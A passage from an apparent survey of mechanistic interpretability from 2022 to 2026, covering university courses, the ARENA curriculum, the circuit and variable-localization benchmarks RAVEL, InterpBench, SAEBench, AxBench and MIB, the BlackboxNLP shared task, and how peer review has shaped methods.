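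The defence is stronger for the specific work that Olah described in 2021. InDeep's partners wanted explanations that users of language software would find helpful, and the NSF paid for a shared instrument. Open Philanthropy offered professors money to work out a network's algorithms as an end in itself, before leading conferences had accepted a paper under the name "mechanistic interpretability". By 2026 the largest foundations were less willing to pay for such work without evidence of a practical benefit. A researcher who wants to explain a network completely, but can't promise that the explanation will detect a lie, may now do better with a public funder such as the ERC, which lets applicants choose the research question.

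## University courses and structured curricula, 2022 to 2026

The early teaching material came mostly from companies and forums. In 2021 Anthropic researchers posted the Transformer Circuits exercises, in which readers write out an attention head's weights by hand so that it carries out a chosen algorithm. Neel Nanda wrote several of the guides that followed. Nanda and Smith listed the skills a beginner needs, such as linear algebra, and argued that most people greatly overestimate what is required. Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to explain jargon that was scattered across many papers. *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability* directed readers to Callum McDougall's coding tutorials. McDougall's exercises became part of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches a five-week course in London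 and puts its material online for free.

### What a beginner builds

ARENA learners first write a small transformer like GPT-2, train it and generate text from it. Next they look for induction heads using TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations. They can then replicate the indirect object identification study, including its path patching, and go on to superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, participants in London had five days to cover this material.

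*New ARENA material* (2026) announced further exercises. In one set, learners build attribution graphs from scratch, writing code to record activations, calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones and remove the weak links, before they try Anthropic's library. In another exercise, they work out why an experiment in steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, failed. ARENA used to advise against AI coding assistants, but the announcement recommends that more people use them to get through the material faster.

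ARENA's exercises follow current research closely. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, topics in the interpretability section should be active research areas. This was one reason for leaving out causal tracing, the form of activation patching used in ROME. Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores activations one location at a time. Three of the five exercise sets in ARENA's new chapter on alignment science draw directly on Anthropic's blog on that subject, so a company's choice of problems can reach students within months.

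Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, recommends spending at most a month on the basics. Learners should be able to code activation patching and linear probes, use an existing SAE, and find the text that most activates a given part of a model. One exercise is to make GPT-2 small happier:

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 small on all of them and save the residual stream at a middle layer.
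3. Subtract the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. The result is a steering vector.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 small answers other prompts.
5. Ask a language model to rate how happy the answers seem, and check that the rating goes up.

Nanda suggests following the basics with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He thinks academics often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

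### Neural Mechanics at Northeastern

Bau's laboratory built its spring 2026 course, "Neural Mechanics", around teams made up of a doctoral student from outside computer science, one or more computer science students, and a mentor from the laboratory (Northeastern University, 2026). Each team picks a concept from the doctoral student's field, studies how language models represent it, and tries to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. The suggested concepts include burden of proof in law, politeness in linguistics and harmony in music.

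Teams apply each week's method to their own concept.

| Week | Method | Work on the team's project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logit lens | Pitch a concept to the class |
| 2 | Steering | Show first plots, using the logit lens or Neuronpedia |
| 3 | Building test questions and scoring answers | Test the concept on several models and choose one |
| 4 | Geometry of representations | Make interactive plots |
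| 5 | Causal tracing and activation patching | Run causal experiments and start the paper |
| 6 | Probes | Train a probe for the concept |
| 7 | Measuring the effect of each input token | Draft the introduction |
| 8 | Circuits | Refine the hypothesis and repeat experiments |
| 9 | How circuits form in training | Test more models or a wider range of cases |
| 10–14 | Feedback, writing and peer review | Finish the paper by 22 April |

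The logit lens applies a model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows roughly what word the model would output if it stopped there. In week 5 students also read about function vectors. In a function-vector experiment described in Bau Lab's *Week 0*, researchers gave a model pairs of opposites such as "small:big", saved the output of its attention heads, and inserted that output while the model read "The word 'fast' means". The model answered "slow", although the second prompt contained no examples of opposites.

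The course spends a lot of time on how probes can mislead. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the example of a probe trained to detect whether a sentence mentions France. If most of the training sentences about France also mention Paris, the probe may only detect Paris, so students should test it on sentences about France that don't mention Paris. They should also retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the retrained probe still appears accurate, it is memorising examples rather than detecting a concept.

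Students then compare the probe with an intervention. If the probe works but patching the same layer has no effect, the tutorial teaches that the model holds the information but doesn't use it for this task. That conclusion is too strong, because the model may have a backup that compensates for the patch, as GPT-2 small does for the indirect object task.

### Actionable Interpretability at Northeastern

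Byron Wallace taught a second course at Northeastern University that semester, and *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) gives its schedule. Wallace wanted students to ask how interpretability could help people who build models and experts who use them. From January to mid-February, the class worked through probes, the logit lens, induction heads, SAEs, circuits and written reasoning. A notebook introduced probing and patching, but students spent most sessions discussing papers.

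One student led each discussion, a "Reviewer 1" pointed out a paper's strengths, and a "Reviewer 2" criticised it. Presentations and critiques counted for 40% of the grade, participation for 10% and a group project for 50%. The readings included material that Reviewer 2 could use. The SAE session, for example, included a paper showing that SAEs can find seemingly meaningful features in an untrained transformer with random weights. A later session covered two "interpretability illusions", one of them about the BERT directions whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset.

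From late February, students read studies of whether explanations help users make better predictions or stop them from trusting an AI system too much. They also read a warning that users' ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. A guest speaker then discussed racial and demographic bias in medical language models, including an attempt to detect and reduce it with SAEs. The last methods sessions covered steering models and editing facts in their weights. The two Northeastern courses taught many of the same techniques, but Wallace's focuses more directly on whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

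### Courses at other universities

In 2026, Stanford received more than 200 applications for the first offering of CS 221M. It expanded the class but lacked the staff, mentors and computing resources to admit everyone. The four instructors included Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger. Geiger was by then affiliated with the start-up Goodfire, which also supplied the course manager. Students spent five weeks on lectures, most with interactive notebooks, and about four weeks on guest lectures, including ones by Nanda and by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic.

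Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* allotted 75% of the grade to reproducing a key figure from a published paper and explaining it clearly enough for a classmate to follow. Students did not have to discover anything new, and each group had a doctoral student or industry researcher as a mentor.

In *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a course at Tel Aviv University, Geva and Gottesman (2025) set two main papers a week from late October to January, and students discussed them in assigned roles. Five of the first weeks also had a coding exercise with a published solution. The course started with probes, worked through the parts of a transformer, and ended with how models recall facts and how circuits form in training. Geva co-wrote about a quarter of the main papers, including one on how models complete the phrase "Beats Music is owned by".

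*Software Project* (2025), a course at Saarland University in Germany, first teaches six methods, each through a short lecture, a practical session and homework. Students then have about ten weeks for a small project, with a report and code due at the end of March. The instructor warns that the course is about as much work as a bachelor's thesis. In Carcassi's project course at the University of Amsterdam, *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025), students present papers for one week and then apply existing software in groups.

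Other formats need fewer resources. A seminar at the University of Utah meets for an hour a week and grades students on participation. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group that spends four weeks on the purpose of interpretability before covering methods. Its final reading is about language models that coordinate to write misleading explanations of a network's features. *Transformer Architecture LLMs and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a graduate seminar listed under a biology course code, covers circuits and attribution graphs.

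### What the syllabuses have in common

The table shows which methods have their own session in five of these courses.

| Method | Neural Mechanics | Actionable Interpretability | Stanford | Tel Aviv | Saarland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes, as causal mediation | Only through circuits | Yes |
| Circuits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
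| SAEs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional paper | No |

Probes are the only topic with a session in all five courses, although some surveys don't count a probe alone as mechanistic. Two of the courses mention SAEs in their descriptions but have no session devoted to them. Only Stanford's course teaches the theory of causal abstraction, which is its instructors' speciality.

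The three courses with weekly reading lists, at Northeastern and Tel Aviv, all assign ROME and Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to put activations into words. ARENA, by contrast, decided not to teach ROME's method. Neural Mechanics and the Tel Aviv course also assign the indirect object paper, which ARENA teaches too, but Wallace chose a paper on statistical tests for circuits instead.

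The university courses assign a substantial amount of older NLP research. Wallace and Geva both assign a 2019 study that used probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, and Neural Mechanics assigns work from the same period on control tasks for probes. ARENA's new probe exercises start from *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, which found that true and false statements separate along a line in a model's activations. Many of the university teachers come from the older NLP tradition, so their students are less likely than the forum community of 2022 to reinvent probing.

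Courses teach experimental controls much more often than statistics. Neural Mechanics covers confounds and shuffled labels, Stanford spends a session on designing counterfactual inputs, and Wallace assigns several papers on misleading results. But none of the five schedules has a session on how many examples an experiment needs, how to calculate a margin of error, or how to allow for testing hundreds of attention heads at once. Instructors may cover these points in passing, and students can find advice on the forums. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, for example, recommends the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected and recalculating the result each time. A student could learn this in an afternoon, so courses probably leave it out more because of habits in machine learning than because the material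 is difficult.

### How publishable projects affect the choice of problem

Teams in the Neural Mechanics course have about 14 weeks between their pitch and their final paper. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* advises students to find the smallest open-weight model that shows the behaviour they want to study, then look within the first few hours for "signs of life", meaning some visible internal structure. If everything looks like noise, the project may never produce a result. This is sensible advice for a semester, but it favours concepts that current methods can already detect. If many teams follow it, the published papers will make models look easier to interpret than they are.

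The need for novelty has a better effect. Bau Lab tells students that sentiment, subject-verb agreement and arithmetic in small transformers are no longer novel, and that reviewers will doubt a circuit found in only one tiny model. It encourages them to study concepts from medicine, law and other fields. An earlier Bau Lab class handbook, *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, lists student projects on jailbreaks, removing personal information from models and how processing stages vary with model size. Most of these are machine learning questions, so mixing disciplines could make a real difference to what students study. Northeastern has not published a list of the 2026 papers, which would show whether it did.

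Bau Lab also says that carefully validated negative results are publishable, and counts a rigorous investigation as a success whatever the result. Students are therefore under less pressure to get positive results for a grade, though conference reviewers may still expect them. Deadlines also affect teaching. Wallace cancelled a class on 30 March so that students could work on their projects or on papers for COLM, a conference on language models.

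Stanford's replication projects don't require novelty, so students can attempt a method that would be too hard to develop in a few weeks. But a group whose grade depends on reproducing a figure has good reason to choose a paper with reliable code, even though a careful failure to reproduce a result might be more valuable to the field. Teachers can also separate learning from publishing altogether. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, modelled on ARENA's monthly challenges, students work out the algorithm inside a tiny network, such as one that counts the different symbols in a list of ten.

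### Where the students go

None of these university courses has published data on what its students do afterwards. Northeastern invited students to join a study of what they learned, but has not posted results. The Saarland instructor says that some past students published their projects, but does not give a number.

Programmes outside universities report more data. ARENA received about 370 applications for 30 places in its early 2026 course. The 29 participants rated their confidence in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. Their confidence in finding circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7. These are self-ratings made at the end of an enjoyable course rather than test scores. Four participants were already being considered for technical AI safety jobs, and 24 were applying for full-time jobs or planned to, but ARENA's report does not include the number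 hired.

MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, surveyed its former participants and found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. LessWrong posts were the most common type (45%). The survey covers all of AI safety, not just interpretability, and people who apply to such programmes might have published anyway.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* finds that several other programmes advertise success rates without explaining how they calculated them. Courses that turn applicants away could produce better evidence by tracking both the people they admit and those they narrowly reject. ARENA and Stanford have enough applicants to try this, although rejected applicants may be hard to trace and can learn much of the same material online.

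## Shared benchmarks and competitions, 2024 to 2026

For years it was hard to tell which method of finding circuits worked best, because each paper scored its own method in its own way. A circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is measured. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published circuit for the indirect object task three times, changing only what replaced the activations outside it. On a scale where 1 means a match with the full model, the circuit scored 0.956 with averages as replacements, 0.906 with constants learned by training, and 0.644 with values from another sentence.

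A benchmark fixes the data, the models and the scoring so researchers can compare methods directly. Four benchmarks from 2024 and early 2025 each covered part of the problem.

### Four narrower benchmarks

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a thing from other facts about it. If a researcher replaces the "continent" part of a model's activations for Paris with the same part for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the city's language. The best-performing method used directions spread over many neurons rather than single neurons.

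InterpBench, also from 2024, consists of small transformers whose circuits are known, so researchers can check a method's results against the true circuit, which they can't do for a real language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how its designers build each model. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do, and the Tracr compiler turns the program into weights. Compiled weights don't look like those of an ordinary trained network, so the designers then train a new transformer to do the same computation with the same circuit. In one test on an InterpBench model, the best of five methods ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a random ranking.

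SAEBench (2025) scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures. It compared more than 200 SAEs and found that those scoring better on the usual measures, sparsity and accurate reconstruction, were not reliably more useful. AxBench (2025), from Stanford, tests methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in its activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any method that changed the activations, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

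### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, was meant to be a more general standard. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Both tracks use the same four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect object task and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not.

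| Task | What the model must do | Models in the circuit track | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete "John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 for each operation |
| Simple multiple choice | Read "A box is brown" and pick the letter for brown | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
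| ARC (school science questions) | Pick the letter of the right answer | Gemma (easy set only), Llama | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

Some models are not tested on some tasks because Mueller and colleagues included a model on a task only if it got at least 75% of the answers right. The circuit track also includes a fifth model, built using InterpBench's method, and the variable track adds RAVEL's questions about cities.

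Researchers can download training, validation and public test data. To get an official score, they upload their circuits, and the organisers run them on a private test set. For the indirect object task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Keeping this set private stops researchers from fitting a method to the exact test examples, but they can still design one around the four tasks.

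### Scoring a circuit

Each example in MIB comes with a fixed counterfactual input, such as the apple sentence with the names changed. To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the model on the original input but gives every part outside the circuit the value it has on the counterfactual. The measure *m* is the average score for the right answer minus the score for the answer that would be right on the counterfactual. For a circuit *C* in a network *N*, faithfulness is

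*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is an empty circuit, with every part patched.

Suppose the full model scores the right answer 4 higher than the counterfactual answer, so *m*(*N*) = 4. With everything patched, it scores the counterfactual answer 2 higher, so *m*(∅) = −2. If the circuit alone gives *m*(*C*) = 2.5, its faithfulness is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. The original indirect object study compared its circuit with the model by a plain ratio, which here would give 2.5 / 4 ≈ 0.63.

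A method for finding circuits usually ranks all of a model's parts or connections, and a researcher can cut the ranking off anywhere to get a circuit. Each faithfulness score describes only one circuit, so MIB tests circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, plots faithfulness against size, and summarizes the curve with two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best.

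A method can match a perfect copy of the model on CPR but do worse on CMD. For example, its circuits might have a faithfulness of 0.5 up to a quarter of the model, 1.5 from there to half the model, and 1 for anything larger. Its CPR is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as for a perfect copy. Its CMD is 0.25, because CMD counts faithfulness either above or below 1 as an error.

CPR can exceed 1 because some parts of a model push its output away from the right answer, as the two heads in GPT-2 small do with "Mary" in the apple sentence. A circuit that omits them can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues kept both scores because researchers had been using "circuit" both for the parts that make a model good at a task and for the parts that reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes.

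### Which circuit methods did best

The most direct way to rank connections is to patch each one and record the effect. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 connections by MIB's count, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients instead. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation between the two inputs by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Estimating the effects of all connections takes two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass.

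This fails when the slope at one point is misleading. Suppose the output rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching it would change the output by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. Here the average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct answer.

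Edge attribution with integrated gradients was generally the best of MIB's baselines. On the indirect object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. CPR rose most for Gemma, from 1.29 with a single gradient to 3.20. With Llama, however, a single gradient gave a better (lower) CMD on both the simple multiple-choice questions and the hard science questions.

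The methods ranked differently on the InterpBench model, the only one with a known right answer. One version of integrated gradients came first of five with 0.81, and the other came last with 0.71. A single-gradient method that patches with averages came second with 0.78, although its CMD on the indirect object task in GPT-2 was 0.29, about ten times that of the leaders. One small artificial model is weak evidence, and the methods were scored there on which connections they picked instead of on behaviour. Still, the disagreement means that a good CMD on a real model doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

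### Finding a variable inside a model

MIB's other track is based on causal abstraction, the Stanford method that matches the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network's activations. The match is valid only if changing the activations and then reading off the variables gives the same result as reading off the variables first and then changing them in the algorithm.

To work out 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, and then adds 1, 2 and the carried 1 to get 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the person did the first sum with the carry from the second, the answer would be 32.

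An interchange intervention can test whether particular activations in a language model hold the carry in an addition problem. The experimenter runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and saves those activations, then runs it on 17 + 25 with the saved activations swapped in. If the model answers 32, the activations behaved as the carry should. If it answers 42, they probably didn't hold the carry, or the model had another copy. If it answers 77, they held the whole answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the answer predicted by the hypothesized addition algorithm.

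The difficult part is knowing what to swap, since a model may spread a variable over many neurons that also do other jobs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small set of directions and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them. If *P* is the matrix that picks out this part, *h*₁ is the activation on the original input and *h*₂ the one on the other input, the new activation is

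*h* = *P* *h*₂ + (*I* − *P*) *h*₁,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged.

Suppose there are only two neurons, *h*₁ = (3, 1), *h*₂ = (1, 5), and the direction gives both neurons equal weight. The part of *h*₁ along that direction is (2, 2), and the rest is (1, −1). The part of *h*₂ along it is (3, 3). Swapping that part into *h*₁ gives (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2), an activation that neither input produced. DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the swaps give the predicted answers, without changing the model's weights.

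The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons and SAE features to swap were selected with a learned mask.

| What the experimenter swaps | A city's continent | The carry | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 | 35 | 46 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 47 | 66 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 38 | 58 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 54 | 77 |

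DAS usually did best, which isn't surprising because it learns new directions for each variable. The comparison between SAE features and raw neurons is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask. MIB reports 16 such comparisons on Gemma and Llama, covering city facts, arithmetic carrying and both multiple-choice tasks, and the neurons had the higher average in all of them. When only the best layer is compared, the SAE features scored higher in three, by one point each.

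This was an important negative result because company teams and Fudan had devoted a great deal of computing to SAEs, expecting features to be better units than neurons. But it covers only a few variables that the researchers had named beforehand, and SAEs are also meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Another method trained without labels did better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions and finds the main directions within each. On the city questions, this method beat SAEs and a standard statistical method by 3 to 16 points, and it beat selected neurons in five of six cases. Those scores come from MIB's validation data, not its private test set.

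Some variables were hard for every method. In Gemma, DAS averaged only 31% on the carry variable in addition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) found that swapping along random directions scored 26%. Gemma may not add by carrying, in which case a low score is the correct result.

### The 2025 competition

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task, a competition that scores every team on the same data. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call went out on 14 May and results were due on 1 August. Teams could submit twice a week and could enter only some of the models and tasks.

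Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that four teams entered ten methods. Three of the teams worked on circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). Their best entry averaged scores from three kinds of edge attribution with scores from edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to remove. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection could seem to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

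| Method | GPT-2, indirect object: CMD | GPT-2, indirect object: CPR | Llama, simple multiple choice: CMD | Llama, simple multiple choice: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, single gradient | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Combined methods (Mondorf) | 0.03 | 2.43 | No entry | No entry |
| Stable connections (Nikankin) | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
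| Whole paths (Brunello) | 0.02 | 2.24 | No entry | No entry |

The two scores in a row must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 are on average at least 1.43 away from 1. The same ranking of connections can produce both kinds of circuit. Keeping the connections with the largest positive scores gives a circuit that does the task very well, while keeping those with the largest scores, positive or negative, gives one that behaves more like the model.

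The gains varied by model and task. Combining methods raised CPR on every task that Mondorf and colleagues entered, though only from 1.16 to 1.19 for Qwen on multiple-choice questions. Nikankin's team had some of the lowest CMD scores, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions its CMD was about three times that of integrated gradients. The path method did well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen, where its CMD on the indirect object task was 0.57.

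The fourth team, led by Hirlimann, added non-linear steps to DAS during training. On the questions about cities, this raised Llama's average accuracy by 8 to 12 points over ordinary DAS, and a simpler version did about as well as a more flexible one. It didn't help with the carry, where the team entered only one version, which scored 53% against 54% for ordinary DAS.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method, like a powerful probe, can "find" almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The competition didn't test for this, so the new method's higher accuracy doesn't yet show that it describes the model better.

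### Why so few teams entered

Four teams took part, which is few for a field whose NeurIPS workshop, held a month after BlackboxNLP, received 320 submissions. The teams were also less varied than four separate groups would be. Eight of the nine people on Hirlimann's team were also on Mondorf's, and Nikankin's team included Arad and Belinkov, who helped organise the competition.

The entries were also incomplete. The circuit results cover 11 combinations of task and model, of which Mondorf's team and Brunello's team each entered three and Nikankin's team entered nine. No team entered the hard science questions or the InterpBench model. The entries share so few combinations that the tables can't show which method is best overall. Arad and colleagues suggest that teams ran short of memory, time or access to GPUs, and note that they didn't measure how much computing each method needed.

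Incentives probably played a part. Entrants had 11 weeks, mostly over the summer, and the reward was a report of up to four pages. A researcher with a strong new method could instead test it on MIB's public data and publish the results in a conference paper. Several did so in 2026. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used MIB's code, changed only how gradients were calculated, and took the scores for competing methods from the original MIB paper. Reusing code and scores makes methods much easier to compare than they were before 2025, which was the benchmark's main purpose. But papers that use only public data lose the protection of the private test set.

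In 2026 the workshop held a different kind of contest, a Reproducibility Challenge. BlackboxNLP (2026) invited participants to take a published interpretability paper and strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones mattered, or test the method on other models and languages. It welcomed negative results. This is easier than inventing a method that tops a leaderboard, and it suits students who have just learned to replicate a paper.

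### The leaderboard since the competition

MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the competition. By September 2026, the top circuit method was Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), from Stanford. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for MAttr on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

MAttr learns one score for each part of the model. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, and blends the others with their counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores to make the right answer's lead as large as possible. Because the circuit size varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for both small and large circuits.

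The full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition, so a CPR of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model itself does. That is a large error if the circuits are meant to describe how the model behaves. Arora and colleagues themselves note that the logit difference has no upper limit, so a huge score at one circuit size can hide poor scores at others.

Arora and colleagues also point out that CPR mostly measures large circuits. Circuits with up to 5% of the model's parts are usually the ones worth explaining, but they make up only a twentieth of the range over which MIB computes the area under the faithfulness curve. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. The researchers propose a metric called compactness, which measures how often the right answer scores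 higher than the wrong one, rather than by how much, and gives each doubling in circuit size equal weight. Their method also does well on compactness, so its lead isn't due only to CPR's flaws.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own JuntaLearner method on MIB's public test data. JuntaLearner had the better CMD from a single untuned run. A researcher who wants a circuit that matches the model would therefore choose a different method from one who goes by the leaderboard's top CPR score.

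The variable track is less active. In November 2026 Muratore and Mathis reported that it had no entries for arithmetic. They also found that the arithmetic results in MIB's conference paper differed from those in its latest online version, and that they could reproduce only the online version's results from the released code.

Muratore and Mathis's results show how comparisons with published baselines can mislead. DAS needs a complete algorithm to calculate the right answer for each swap. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and gets everything else from the model. On the easy science questions, it averaged 97% at locating Llama's answer, compared with 88% for the published DAS result. But the DAS baseline had trained on fewer pairs and for fewer steps. In a separate comparison with the same data and training, the two methods performed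 about equally well. The advantage of their method is that it needs less information, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Whether localization is the right target

CPR and CMD test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour when the rest of the model is patched, but not whether the model depends on that circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a score called "kill", which measures how much performance falls when the circuit itself is patched, and another called "net", which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. A circuit made of general-purpose parts could do well on faithfulness and "kill" but badly on "net", because removing it would damage other tasks too.

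Backup heads also distort rankings. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which made the backups look more important. When they also held later parts of the model fixed, so that nothing could compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

A circuit can miss nearly all of a model's errors and still have an excellent average score if those errors are rare. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 sentences. The circuit that scored 0.956 agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding attention heads at selected positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.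 The original circuit had therefore left out a part of the model that caused many of the errors.

The gap between how often circuits reproduced right and wrong answers was smaller on MIB's science questions, and differences in Llama's certainty partly explained it. On the hard questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as uncertain as the wrong ones. On the indirect object task, the gap remained even among equally uncertain answers.

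A related problem affects the variable track. Muratore and Mathis trained one set of directions on the correct answers to science questions and another on Gemma's own answers, right or wrong. They then used each set to swap activations from questions Gemma had answered wrongly into a second question. Gemma carried the wrong answer over to the second question 85.9% of the time with the directions trained on its own answers, compared with 72.1% with those trained on correct answers. MIB scored the correct-answer directions slightly higher, 71.5% to 70.0%, because it checks for the right answer on questions the model gets right. Its ranking would therefore lead someone studying why a model fails to choose the less effective directions.

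Reverse engineering also requires explaining what the parts do, but a method can top MIB's leaderboard with a list of connections and no account of what any of them does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) makes this objection and introduces a benchmark for explaining circuits. It gives AI agents circuits from InterpBench and tests whether the agents can explain what the components do and how they work together. The explanations can be checked against a program that somebody wrote beforehand, so the test can't use a real language model, whose program nobody knows.

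## How peer review changed the methods, 2023 to 2026

In 2022, researchers worked out one circuit in GPT-2 small and described what each group of heads did. By 2026, a method could top the MIB leaderboard without anyone explaining what any head did. Peer review may be one reason for the change, because a reviewer with about four weeks can judge a table of scores more easily than a long study of a single case. If reviewers therefore reward new methods, numbers, baselines and causal tests, researchers who need to publish will supply them, and detailed studies of single cases will become rarer.

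### From one poem to many models

In a 2025 article, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". Using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. They then suppressed those features and added one for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

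In *What's the Plan?*, which ICLR accepted, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's work on rhyme planning into a measurement that works on many models. In their project report on Manifund, they objected that Anthropic "only provides a single piece of evidence for this for a single prompt", and said they wanted detailed, quantitative evidence. Anthropic had also added planned words to 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the added word. Their own method, which needs no transcoder, steers a model towards a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", by adding an average difference between activations. The experiments cost $600 to $800 in computing.

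Covering more models created a new problem, because scores for different models are less comparable than they look. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.2 3B and reproduced the published fall in the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%. But the steering vector had a length of 4.0 in one model and 116.1 in another, so multiplying both vectors by the same number disturbs the second model far more.

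Circuit research has also gained more controls. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which includes the indirect object task, describes circuit searches with 30 random seeds and uses separate sets of prompts to find, validate and test the circuits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the effect of disabling chosen heads with 1,000 random controls and uses 2,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uncertainty. Both papers still study GPT-2.

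Conferences also ask for reproducibility directly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces the NeurIPS checklist, according to which answering "No" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". NeurIPS doesn't require public code, but authors must provide some reasonable way for others to reproduce the results.

### How one reviewer's objection changed a paper

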